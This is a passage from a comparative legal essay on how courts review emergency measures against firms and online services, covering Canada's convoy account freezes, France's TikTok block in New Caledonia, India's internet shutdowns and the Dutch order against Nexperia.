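The German decision contains the clearest account of how a government's leeway shrinks. A law that is valid at first can become unconstitutional if its factual assumptions stop holding. The longer the law lasts, the less the legislature may rely on an uncertain forecast if it could have obtained better evidence. This differs from the European Court of Human Rights' rule that scrutiny becomes stricter as an emergency subsides. Under the German rule, a closure can lose its justification while the danger remains as great, if officials have failed to find out whether it works.

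Parliament had built some review into the emergency brake. The restrictions ended in a district when infections fell, a public health institute kept collecting data, and the whole law expired on 30 June 2021. Within about two weeks of the law taking effect, the government exempted vaccinated and recovered people from several of the rules. The judges found no breach of the duty over so short a period, and did not decide whether a longer pandemic would require better data.

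South Africa's minister reconsidered the tobacco ban when the lockdown level changed, and consulted newer medical literature before issuing regulation 45. What a government can reasonably be expected to learn depends on the question. A clinical study of whether quitting for a month makes COVID-19 milder might have taken longer than the ban. Finding out whether smokers were still buying cigarettes was much easier, and the Cape Town researchers did it with an online survey in less than two weeks.

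## Canada's Emergencies Act and the freezing of convoy accounts

Canada's Emergencies Act has a much stricter last-resort clause than South Africa's disaster law, which let a minister declare a disaster without showing that existing laws were inadequate. Canada's federal cabinet may declare an emergency only if no other law of Canada can deal with the situation effectively. The cabinet first used the act in February 2022, to end blockades by truck drivers and other protesters. It ordered banks, payment companies and crowdfunding platforms to cut off the protesters' money. A public inquiry found in 2023 that the declaration was justified. Two courts have since ruled it unlawful, and the government has appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada.

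### What the act requires

Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which the government had used in 1970 after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Under the older statute, a proclamation was "conclusive evidence" of war or insurrection, so judges could not review it. The first draft of the new act would have let the cabinet declare an emergency whenever it was "of the opinion" that one existed. According to the Federal Court of Appeal in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), legislators changed this to require a belief "on reasonable grounds" so that people could challenge a declaration in court.

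Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation. The situation must either endanger people's lives, health or safety on a scale beyond a province's capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty, security and territory. In both cases, the last-resort clause also requires that the situation "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada".

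A national emergency must also belong to one of four kinds, which give the cabinet different powers over firms:

| Kind of emergency | Cause | First time limit | Powers that affect firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | 90 days | Requisition property; regulate the supply of essential goods |
| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada | 30 days | Ban the use of specified property; take control of public utilities |
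| International | Coercion or serious violence involving Canada and another country | 60 days | Control a whole industry; appropriate property |
| War | Real or imminent armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | 120 days | Any order reasonably believed "necessary or advisable" |

In the first three kinds, the cabinet can also direct people to provide essential services, for reasonable compensation.

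In 2022 the cabinet declared a public order emergency, which required reasonable grounds to believe that "threats to the security of Canada" existed and that they amounted to a national emergency. Parliament took the definition of such threats from the statute that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the country's domestic intelligence agency. The relevant part covers activities that support the threat or use of "serious violence" against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose.

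### The convoy and the economic order

In January 2022 Canada began requiring cross-border truck drivers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A convoy of protesters reached Ottawa on 28 January, and by 14 February about 500 trucks and other vehicles were in the city centre. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge at Windsor, Ontario, the busiest in the country. Police cleared the bridge on 13 February. The next day, police arrested 11 people at Coutts, Alberta, and seized 14 firearms. Four of the 11 faced charges of conspiracy to murder.

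The cabinet declared the emergency on 14 February. Regulations made the next day banned people from joining, travelling to or supplying any assembly likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting trade or traffic, interfering with critical infrastructure or supporting serious violence. They also let officials require tow-truck operators to remove vehicles in return for reasonable compensation.

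A separate order dealt with money. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) applied to banks, credit unions, insurers, investment dealers, payment companies and crowdfunding platforms. It gave them several duties towards a "designated person", meaning anyone directly or indirectly involved in the banned activities:

1. They had to stop handling that person's property and stop providing financial services.
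2. They had to check continually whether they held any such property.
3. They had to report the property, and transactions involving it, to CSIS or the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force.
4. Crowdfunding platforms and payment companies that held such property also had to register with Canada's financial intelligence agency and report suspicious and large transactions.

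Nobody could sue a firm for complying with the order. Unlike the British direction against Bank Mellat, it named no target, so each firm had to work out which of its customers were breaking the regulations. The RCMP supplied information on about 57 people and entities. To identify others, it told firms to "leverage the news" and other public information, including social media.

As a result, firms froze about 257 accounts. Isabelle Jacques, an assistant deputy minister at Finance Canada, told a parliamentary committee that the industry's figure was about 280 financial products, including credit cards and lines of credit. These products held about C$8 million, of which C$3.8 million came from a payment service provider. Firms began to release the money on 21 February, the cabinet revoked the emergency on 23 February, and by 24 February no accounts remained frozen under the order.

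### What counted as a threat to security

Two civil liberties groups and two protesters with frozen accounts challenged the declaration. The measures had already ended, but Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court agreed to hear the case because a future government might use the act in the same way. He ruled against the government on 29 January 2024. Three appeal judges unanimously dismissed its appeal on 16 January 2026.

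The attorney general argued that judges should defer heavily to the cabinet in a fast-moving crisis. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the cabinet has wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency, but only once the legal conditions for doing so exist. The court asked whether the cabinet had compelling and credible information to support its belief that those conditions were met. Lord Bingham had treated the existence of an emergency as a largely political question in the Belmarsh case, but the Canadian judges had a detailed statutory definition to apply and knew that Parliament had written it to allow judicial review.

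The case depended partly on the meaning of "serious violence", which Parliament had not defined. The attorney general suggested that the phrase excluded only minor violence, such as throwing tomatoes at politicians. The judges, drawing on the Criminal Code, held that violence against people had to involve at least bodily harm to qualify.

Three of the five reasons in the proclamation concerned the economy, trade relations and supplies. The attorney general argued that making a bridge unusable could endanger people as much as damaging it. The judges thought that, on this reading, any protest that blocked a pipeline or railway could justify an emergency. They said that Parliament could add economic harm to the definition of "threats to the security of Canada". Mosley had already said that the government's other reasons would have been enough if Parliament had left that term undefined.

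The remaining evidence, of violence against people, was thin outside Coutts. In its written explanation, the cabinet cited violence that "could" follow and threats that nobody had linked to the convoy. CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet its statute's definition of a threat to security. Ministers were free to disagree with CSIS. On 14 February the head of the civil service asked for another assessment, but the prime minister declared the emergency before anyone had written it. In its final memorandum to him, the civil service advised that the legal definition was met but warned that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

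### Whether the police had run out of powers

The judges read the last-resort clause less strictly than they could have. They accepted that a cabinet in a crisis can't review every statute, and that ordinary law must be effective in practice to count as an alternative. Mosley had likewise said that a government need not try every tool first, but he held that it cannot use the act just because the act is convenient or "may work better than other tools".

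The police already had many tools under existing law. They could arrest people for blocking a highway, carrying weapons to a public meeting or disobeying a court order, and an Ontario court had issued an injunction against the Ottawa protesters. Police from elsewhere in Ontario could reinforce the city's force, officers from other provinces could receive emergency appointments, and the RCMP could enforce the Criminal Code anywhere in the country. Just before the declaration, the RCMP's commissioner, Brenda Lucki, emailed the public safety minister's chief of staff that the police had "not yet exhausted all available tools". She later testified that she was unable to present this view to the ministers who met on 13 February.

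The judges concluded that Ottawa had lacked police officers and leadership rather than laws. Neither the regulations nor the economic order provided more officers. By the same reasoning, a regulator that has the power to close a dangerous plant but too few inspectors to do so would have trouble meeting the clause's requirement that existing law be ineffective, because an emergency declaration would not supply inspectors. A regulator whose ordinary procedure takes six months would have a stronger case.

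Government lawyers told the court that soldiers lacked the training and equipment to help, and that riot offences apply only once a riot has begun. The judges refused to consider these explanations because they were missing from the cabinet's written reasons. This approach is stricter than the one in *Shvidler*, where the UK Supreme Court considered all the evidence filed up to the hearing. The Canadian approach gives officials a strong reason to record, before they act, which ordinary powers they considered and why those would fail.

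The cabinet also had to show that the situation exceeded the capacity or authority of the provinces. Most provinces had said they could cope, and only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland appear to have supported the declaration. The cabinet did not need the provinces' consent because the effects were not confined to one province, but it did not address their objections in its reasons. The judges also distinguished a province's unwillingness to act from an inability to act. They held that the declaration was unreasonable and ultra vires.

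The attorney general accused both courts of hindsight, and the complaint has some merit on one point. The appeal judges relied partly on an RCMP report to show that existing powers were working, but officers seem to have written it a few hours after the declaration. The judges later accepted that the cabinet might not have known on 15 February that the Coutts blockade was over. The reopening of the Ambassador Bridge is better evidence, because the memorandum to the prime minister mentioned the police operation there.

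### The frozen accounts and the Charter

The courts also found that the measures breached the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Under the regulations, a person who stood quietly with a sign could face up to five years in prison because other people at the protest were blocking traffic. The government failed to justify this limit on expression under the *Oakes* test because less drastic means were available. It could have confined the ban to Ontario and Alberta, or to people who were blocking roads, as Nova Scotia and Ontario had already done in their own emergency rules.

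The attorney general replied that the police had to clear everyone from the protest sites to restore order safely. The appeal judges relied on Chief Justice McLachlin's wording in *Hutterian Brethren*. The religious objectors in that case had lost despite this wording, but it helped the protesters here because the judges accepted that a milder measure only had to be sufficient.

The two courts disagreed about whether freezing accounts under the economic order was a seizure under section 8 of the Charter, which protects against unreasonable search and seizure. Mosley treated it as one. The appeal judges held that section 8 protects privacy, not the enjoyment of property. They reasoned that blocking an account did not reveal anything about its owner, so the freeze was neither a search nor a seizure.

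The duty to share customers' information breached section 8. Banks that had "reason to believe" a customer was a designated person had to give the police that customer's private financial records without a warrant, and the customer could not contest this. The police could then use the records as evidence in a prosecution. The judges said the order had in effect deputised the banks as agents of the RCMP, and they found it "troubling in the extreme" that banks might identify suspects from news reports and social media.

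The attorney general argued that the order was urgent and had to apply nationwide because participants and donations came from across the country. The judges again found that the government had milder options. It could have barred the police from using the records in prosecutions without a court's permission, required stronger grounds for suspicion, given banks reliable information about their customers' activities, or created a way to challenge a designation.

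For a firm, the ruling on the freeze may be the more important one. The Charter contains no general right to property, so a company whose accounts the government blocks cannot demand the proportionality test that Bank Mellat and Shvidler received in Britain. The Canadian Bill of Rights, an older federal statute, protects property through due process of law, but the appeal judges did not decide whether the freeze complied with it because no party properly before them had raised the point. The claimants' success against the declaration was therefore especially important, because the economic order depended on the declaration. No bank or platform was among the claimants, although the order had required such firms to investigate their own customers.

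### The Rouleau inquiry

The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after the government declares an emergency. Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, led the inquiry, the Public Order Emergency Commission, which reported in February 2023. He concluded that the cabinet had met the act's "very high threshold", though CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds* reports that he did so "with reluctance".

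Rouleau agreed with the courts that economic losses alone could not justify a declaration. In remarks reported in *Emergencies Act crackdown on 'Freedom Convoy' was justified*, he said ministers could consider the effects on health and public safety when a sudden, prolonged disruption stops people from earning a living. The appeal judges found no evidence that the trade disruption had put anyone's health or safety seriously at risk.

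The deeper disagreement was about how far ministers may act on a danger that is still developing. Rouleau thought ministers could reasonably fear that the protests were becoming dangerous and unmanageable. He found "credible and compelling evidence" for their belief, according to The Post Millennial's *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, report concludes*. The courts applied almost the same standard of evidence and found that the cabinet had not met it. Rouleau also thought that reasonable people could disagree about the meaning of words such as "threat" and "serious". That was a fair point about "serious violence", since the act had never been used before and the cabinet had no ruling under it to follow. But even on the attorney general's looser reading, the written explanation contained little specific evidence of violence beyond Coutts.

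Mosley admitted that he had at first leaned towards the government's side and might have supported the declaration if he had been in the cabinet. The attorney general emphasized this admission. The appeal judges replied that it showed only that judges would sometimes make mistakes too if they were in ministers' positions.

The government's practical argument was that nobody had identified an existing power that could end the crisis, whereas the emergency measures had ended it. The timing partly supports this, since the Ottawa occupation had lasted more than two weeks before the declaration and ended a week after it. But the police also arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles between 17 and 21 February, so it is hard to tell how much the account freeze contributed.

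Rouleau considered most of the financial measures appropriate, but he criticised the lack of any procedure for releasing accounts. Canada Local News' *Report calls out policing failures, Ontario's inaction during 'unsafe and chaotic' protest* (2023) quotes him as saying that a freeze meant to persuade people to leave should have had "a mechanism to unfreeze accounts once people complied". Without clear rules, banks did not know when a customer had stopped being a designated person. His objection was narrower than the courts', and officials could have met it without weakening the freeze.

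Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a legal commentary, observes that courts in common law countries have usually deferred automatically to declared emergencies. The Canadian courts did not, but their rulings may not be final. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals by the two civil liberties groups, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Written arguments are due between February and May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date. The issues include how judges should review a declaration and whether the measures breached the Charter.

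### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

The nearest British equivalent is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations without first passing a new statute. It sets three conditions:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it.
3. The need for them is urgent.

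Britain defines an emergency more broadly than Canada defines a public order emergency. The British definition includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting transport, communications or supplies of money, food or fuel, so a long blockade of a major port might qualify even without violence.

The British last-resort clause is also weaker than Canada's. Ministers may use emergency regulations to make a rule that an ordinary statute already allows them to make if relying on that statute would risk serious delay or "might be insufficiently effective". Canada's cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that other laws cannot deal with the situation effectively. A British minister facing the Ottawa protests would have had an easier case to make, though it would still have been unclear what new rules could add, given the shortage of police officers.

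The British act has a stronger proportionality check. Each provision's effect must be "in due proportion" to the part of the emergency it addresses, and whoever makes the regulations must declare that they meet this condition and are compatible with Convention rights. Judges can quash regulations that do not meet these requirements. Ministers may authorise the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation", but a firm that lost its property without payment could still rely on its Convention right to possessions, which has no equivalent in the Canadian Charter.

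The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner unless both houses approve them within seven days of their reaching Parliament. Ministers can make new ones when the old ones expire. Canada's public order emergencies also expire after 30 days, and the cabinet may extend them by up to 30 days at a time if it reviews every order still in force.

Ministers used public health legislation rather than the British act for the COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the act. Some legal scholars disagreed, since the act covers emergencies that are already under way. If Rees-Mogg was right, a government that sees a danger coming has to ask Parliament for new powers before it arrives.

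## France's block of TikTok in New Caledonia

A French prime minister may be able to act when emergency statutes leave a gap, without asking parliament to fill it. In May 2024 the government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The state-of-emergency law let it block online services only for terrorist content, so it relied on a doctrine that French judges had developed during the First World War. France's highest administrative court first refused to suspend the block, then annulled the block ten months after it had ended.

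### The riots and the block

New Caledonia has about 300,000 people, of whom some 112,000 are indigenous Kanaks. A 1998 agreement on decolonisation had limited voting in local elections to people who already lived there and their descendants. In May 2024 the French National Assembly passed a constitutional bill to give the vote to French residents who had lived there for ten years, which would have reduced the Kanak share of the electorate. Riots began on 13 May. The judgment of the Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, describes armed groups, wrecked public buildings, roadblocks and a prison mutiny in the capital, Nouméa. By 23 May six people had died and more than 170 had been injured.

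On 14 May the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, decided to block TikTok. The block and a state of emergency both began the next day, and the block lasted until 29 May. According to RTÉ's *Why did France ban TikTok in Pacific New Caledonia?*, the order was easy to carry out because the territory's only mobile operator was a state-run postal and telecoms office. BBC's *TikTok ban lifted as New Caledonia emergency ends* (2024) reports that many users still got round the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

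TikTok called the decision regrettable and said that no French authority had first asked it to remove any content, but it did not sue. *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* (2024), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, cites a press report that the government had made a deal with TikTok to prevent a challenge. The group challenged the block in court, as did the Ligue des droits de l'homme (Human Rights League) and three individuals. As with the American restrictions on WeChat, people who wanted to use the service brought the case against an order that hurt the company.

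### A doctrine from the First World War

The government did not at first explain which power it was using. Lawyers assumed it was the 1955 law on states of emergency. An amendment to that law, passed in November 2015, a week after the terrorist attacks in Paris, lets the interior minister interrupt any online service that incites or glorifies terrorism. That power did not fit rioting over voting rights. On 20 May the government told the court that it had relied only on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances.

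The doctrine dates from a 1918 ruling about a civil servant named Heyriès. In September 1914, with the German army advancing on Paris, the president had issued a decree suspending a statute that entitled officials to see their files before being disciplined. The court upheld the decree because of the conditions in which the state was working. In 1919, in *Dol and Laurent*, it upheld orders by the naval commander at Toulon that stopped cafés from serving women he regarded as prostitutes. Within a year, then, the doctrine covered orders to private businesses as well as changes to the state's own procedures.

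The Conseil d'État's review of its 2025 case law lists three limits on the doctrine. The circumstances must be exceptional, not merely urgent. The government may use the doctrine only when it cannot deal with the situation under existing rules. And it may take only measures that the situation strictly requires. The second limit is in effect a last-resort clause written by judges. But unlike Canada's clause, which denies the cabinet emergency powers if it is not met, the French doctrine gives the government an extra power when existing statutes are inadequate.

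The legal scholar Marie Laur notes in *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the doctrine fell into disuse after the Second World War as legislation replaced it. The government's decision to revive it therefore surprised French lawyers. The applicants argued that parliament had already legislated on blocking online services during a state of emergency, and had allowed it only in response to terrorism.

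The judges disagreed. They accepted that the 1955 law normally gives the government the means to deal with serious disorder, but held that the government may go beyond it if no measure under that law, another emergency regime or ordinary law can meet the needs of the moment. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of Justice Frankfurter's in the American steel case. He treated Congress's refusal to grant a seizure power as a ban on seizures, while the French judges did not treat parliament's narrow grant of powers as a ban on other measures.

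The court also rejected an argument based on human rights law. Article 10 of the European Convention allows limits on expression only if they are "prescribed by law", and France had not derogated from that requirement. The court answered that its settled case law on exceptional circumstances was a sufficiently foreseeable legal basis. Laur doubts that the European Court of Human Rights would accept this reasoning for a doctrine that governments had rarely used for almost 80 years, though she adds that the European court has historically been lenient towards French emergency measures.

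### Why the urgent application failed

The challengers first used a fast procedure for protecting fundamental freedoms. It requires an applicant to show that a judge needs to intervene within a very short time and that the government has infringed a freedom in a serious and manifestly unlawful way. In *Association « La Quadrature du Net » et autres* (2024), the judge at the Conseil d'État dismissed the applications on 23 May because the challengers had not shown this urgency, and did not rule on whether the block was lawful.

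The applicants had argued that cutting a whole territory off from a major platform was urgent in itself. The judge replied that an infringement of a fundamental freedom does not prove urgency, and that they had produced no evidence that their own circumstances required a quick ruling. He also weighed the public interest in restoring order, and noted the government's claim that the block had helped to reduce tension. Other social networks, newspapers, television and radio were still available. The block would also soon end, because the government had promised to lift it as soon as the unrest stopped.

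None of the applicants was a business losing orders or advertising income each day. Such a business might have met the demand for concrete evidence more easily than a campaign group.

La Quadrature du Net thought the government's case was weak and that the ruling let the judge avoid addressing it. The government had at first suggested to the press that Azerbaijan was interfering through TikTok, but a note by the state's own agency for foreign digital interference did not support this. In court, the government said that rioters had used the app to organise violence. According to La Quadrature du Net, the government's screenshots showed only lawful videos criticising the police and civilian militias. The group also reports that officials said they chose TikTok because the rioters had the same profile as its users, meaning that they were young. La Quadrature du Net was a litigant in the case,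 but the League made a similar complaint about the screenshots in its application.

### Three conditions for a full block

The same groups also brought an ordinary action to annul the decision. On 1 April 2025 the Conseil d'État, sitting in its most solemn formation, ruled in their favour. It began from the principle that the government may not cut off an online communication service except where a statute allows it. In exceptional circumstances it may do so without a statute, but a complete block has to meet three conditions:

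1. The block must be indispensable for dealing with the needs of the moment.
2. No technical means may be immediately available that would allow a measure less harmful to the rights at stake.
3. The block must be temporary, and may last no longer than the government needs to find such a measure and put it in place.

Attal's decision met the first two conditions when he made it. The judges accepted that people were using TikTok to spread calls for violence, that its algorithms made these calls travel very fast, and that no other technical means was immediately available. He was therefore entitled to block the service for a fixed period while officials looked for a narrower measure.

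The block failed the third condition in 2025. Attal had cut off the whole service indefinitely, with the block to end only when the disorder did, rather than as soon as a milder measure became possible. That made it a disproportionate restriction on free expression and access to information. Tying the block to the disorder had helped the government win in May 2024, because its promise to lift the block when calm returned suggested that the block would be short.

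The judges' one example of a milder measure was disabling some of the app's functions, if necessary with TikTok's help. They did not say which functions, but limiting recommendations or sharing in the territory would fit their concern about how fast the algorithms spread violent content. The League had suggested that officials should first have taken the simpler step of asking TikTok to remove posts that incited violence. The judgment does not discuss that option or explain why officials could not have tried it on the first day.

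### A full halt as a bridge

The third condition goes further than the usual less-drastic-means test. A government normally passes that test if no milder measure is available, and can then keep its order in force while the danger lasts. Under the French ruling, a government in that position can still halt the service at once, but it must also look for a narrower alternative and end the halt when one is ready.

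The difference matters most when a danger lasts a long time. Suppose the riots had lasted two months and TikTok's engineers could have disabled the relevant functions in four days. Attal's order would have kept the app offline throughout. The court's rule would have required the app to be restored after four days, without those functions. The rule also gives a company a reason to help find alternatives to a block, and its engineers are likely to know best what they can switch off and how quickly.

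The judges did not set a maximum length for the search for an alternative or say what evidence of it a government has to keep. It is also unclear whether a block may continue until a company that refuses to cooperate gives in. The judges did not say exactly how well the alternative has to work. They referred to measures that would allow the government to achieve its aim, which a later court could read as strictly as the German "equally effective" formula or as loosely as the Canadian "real and substantial" one.

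The Conseil d'État wrote its conditions for online communication services because so many people use these services to speak and take part in public life. It listed freedom of trade and industry among the affected rights but did not annul the block on that ground. A manufacturer could still invoke the general rule that measures under the exceptional circumstances doctrine must be indispensable, but the duty to look for alternative measures might not apply to its factory.

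### Restraint on the executive, or a new power?

The court presents its ruling as a restraint on the government. Blocking a social network without a statute is unlawful in principle, the exceptions are narrow, and judges fully review whether the government has stayed within them. The prime minister lost this case, and a successor who orders a block with no end date will also lose.

Critics say the government now has a power that parliament never granted. heise online's *Without a law* points out that the block would have been lawful if it had included a time limit. Laur argues that once parliament has recognised an emergency and chosen which extra powers to grant, the government can now add others by itself, subject only to review by the judges who created the doctrine. She calls the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for the applicants because it limits how long future bans can last but does not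 prevent them.

The critics are right about the source of the power, because if the judges had held that the 2015 amendment was exhaustive, no French government could have blocked a network over ordinary rioting without new legislation. How much the conditions restrain ministers will depend on whether judges check that officials looked for alternatives, since officials can easily write a time limit into an order. The 2025 ruling is not very encouraging on this point. It cites no specific post that incited violence and does not compare TikTok with other networks that use similar algorithms, although the League had argued that TikTok was no more dangerous than those networks.

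The timing of the annulment weakens the restraint further. The ruling established that the government had broken the law, and each group of applicants received €3,000 towards its costs. But the block had ended ten months earlier, so the ruling restored nobody's access. New Caledonians had lost the app during a dispute over who should be allowed to vote. If the next block lasts two weeks and the judge hearing urgent applications again finds no urgency, the courts will again apply the three conditions only after the block has ended.

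### India's internet shutdowns

India's courts had faced a much larger shutdown five years earlier. In August 2019 the Indian government cut off telephones and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir just before it revoked the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown, which she said had stopped her from publishing the paper's Srinagar edition for two months. The government produced only eight sample orders in court.

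In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India (2020) held that the constitution protects both speech and business conducted over the internet, and that the state may use only the least restrictive measure. The government said it lacked the technology to block only some sites. The judges replied that accepting this would give it "a free pass" to block the whole internet every time. The French court accepted a lack of technical means as a reason for a short block but, like the Indian court, not for an indefinite one.

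The Indian judges also required officials to publish every suspension order, so that people could challenge it, and to review each suspension every seven working days. But the judges did not decide whether the shutdown in Kashmir was proportionate, and instead told the government to review its own orders. In *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), who had acted as lawyers for one of the parties, criticise the court for endorsing a rigorous test and then not applying it. Four days after the judgment, the authorities allowed slow mobile access to an approved list of websites. According to Human Rights Watch's *India*, the region went without 4G mobile internet for 550 days, until February 2021.

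Officials have often ignored the duty to publish. Maheshwari and Daka's *Curtains over Connectivity* (2024) found that most of the state governments responsible for 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024 had not made their orders public. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Revealed* reports that the state of Rajasthan admitted its review committee did not meet and only confirmed orders by circulating them. Secrecy can also defeat a legal challenge, because even if a judge tells the government to produce a missing order, it can delay until the shutdown is over, as The Hindu's *Behind the great Indian Internet shutdown* (2021) explains. Scroll.in's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns* reports that the court dismissed an application to enforce the 2020 requirements from the Foundation for Media Professionals, a journalists' body that had intervened in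 the Bhasin case.

The government eventually wrote much of the judgment into law. Under rules in force since November 2024, officials must publish each order, give reasons for it and limit it to 15 days, after first considering whether other reasonable means would work (Singh, *Explained*, 2026). Shutdowns have also become rarer. NDTV's *8 Times In 10 Months* (2026) counts 32 in 2026 up to 10 October, against a peak of 136 in 2018. These figures do not show how much of the fall is due to the judgment, since there were still 132 shutdowns in the year the court issued it.

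Recent shutdowns in Delhi suggest that officials still treat the rules as optional. During protests in July 2026, the government issued seven orders in six days to suspend mobile internet in the city centre, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest* (2026). Each order covered a period far shorter than the 15-day limit. In October, the police told telecom companies to suspend service again, in a letter marked "Top Secret". The Indian Express' *Delhi internet shutdown* reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation could not find the underlying order on any government website. Without that order, the companies' customers and the courts cannot tell whether officials considered a milder measure.

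## The Dutch order over the chipmaker Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, issued an emergency order against Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. The order became public within two weeks, which left Nexperia better placed than Indians who cannot find the order behind an internet shutdown. But the government has kept secret its legal advice on alternatives to the order, and no court is known to have decided whether the order was proportionate.

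Nexperia makes simple, older types of chip for cars, consumer electronics and telecoms. It grew out of the Dutch company Philips. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese electronics company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament of 19 November, describes a supply chain in two halves, neither of which can operate without the other. Factories in Germany and the United Kingdom make most of the silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them.

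### A statute from 1952

The Goods Availability Act dates from the early Cold War, but no minister used it before 2025. The original text, printed in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), allowed ministers to keep goods available in case of war, danger of war or related extraordinary circumstances. A minister could forbid the holder of any goods to alter them, move them or use them differently without written permission. "Goods" included intangible property, so an order could cover patents. An order could also require compliance outside the Netherlands. The state had to compensate holders for damage. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed risked up to two years in prison or a fine of 100,000 guilders.

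Parliament has since amended the threshold so that a minister may give any order the minister judges necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025), members of parliament asked Karremans which emergency he had relied on. He answered that a serious threat to Dutch economic security can count as an emergency, and that it need only be conceivable. On that reading, a firm has almost no chance of showing that the threshold was not met. Canada's legislators had rejected similar wording when they drafted the Emergencies Act.

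### The danger and the order

According to the timeline in Karremans (2025), *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, the ministry received the first allegations on 18 September that money, technology and intellectual property were moving from Nexperia to a foreign company outside the group. Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, controlled the foreign company and owned most of it. The ministry also learned of advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites. Karremans decided in principle to intervene on 25 September and issued the order on 30 September.

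There was no shortage of chips at the time. Karremans feared that Europe would lose its wafer production, become wholly dependent on other countries, and then suffer serious damage when something interrupted supplies, as COVID-19 had. A court as demanding as South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal in the tobacco case would require proof of each step. Karremans told parliament that the evidence about Zhang was overwhelming, but that he could not describe it without endangering sources and national security.

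The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises the order as a one-year ban on changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and personnel. The company could ask the minister for permission to make such changes. According to the Dutch government (2025), the minister could have decisions "blocked or reversed" if they might harm the company, its future as a Dutch and European enterprise, or the supply chain. Ordinary production could continue and, according to the November letter, had to continue.

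Karremans called the Dutch state a supervisor and rejected many newspapers' reports that it had taken control of Nexperia. The order mainly halted changes, though it also compelled the company to keep producing. Unlike Truman in the steel dispute, Karremans did not take possession of any factories or make the managers run them for the government. A veto over assets, staff and strategy is still a large intrusion, and for a year Wingtech could not have reorganised its own subsidiary without a minister's consent.

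### Why the ministry thought other tools insufficient

Karremans repeatedly told parliament that the ministry had compared several measures for suitability, usability and effectiveness, and that the act was the only suitable and proportionate one. He gave more detail in a debate on 4 December 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*.

The government could not use its investment screening law, which lets it review and block acquisitions, because Wingtech bought Nexperia before the law existed. The ministry had been negotiating safeguards with the company since late 2023, but Karremans said that Zhang had gone behind its back. He said the other available interventions were nationalisation and constitutional emergency powers, and that he had not considered them. When one member asked why laws against industrial espionage were not enough,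 Karremans replied that the act was the only proportionate tool, but did not explain what those laws lacked.

Nationalisation would have been harsher, but a measure milder than the order might still have worked. The order could have covered only transfers of patents, money and machinery out of the group, leaving personnel and other business decisions alone. Karremans may have had good reasons for a wider order, since Zhang was also trying to dismiss European managers who might have resisted him. But the published explanations do not compare the wider order with this narrower one.

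Tom van der Lee, a member of parliament for GroenLinks-PvdA, argued that Karremans should have waited for Nexperia's own directors to go to court. Karremans could still have used the act if they had not sued or had lost. Karremans answered that he had no assurance that the directors would sue, that such cases usually take weeks to produce a suspension, and that the directors could withdraw their case at any time. The court would also consider the company's interests, which might differ from the public's.

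Karremans conceded that the order did not let him dismiss a chief executive and that patents that had already reached China would be hard to recover. The order worked mainly by deterrence, because every director who helped Zhang would risk prosecution.

### The Enterprise Chamber's separate case

The directors sued on 1 October in the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. By 2 October the chamber had provisionally suspended Zhang. After a hearing, it kept the suspension in place, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

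In February 2026 the chamber upheld these measures and ordered an investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. The judges also saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting others inside the company. Zhang's lawyers described him as a businessman trying to steer Nexperia through geopolitical trouble.

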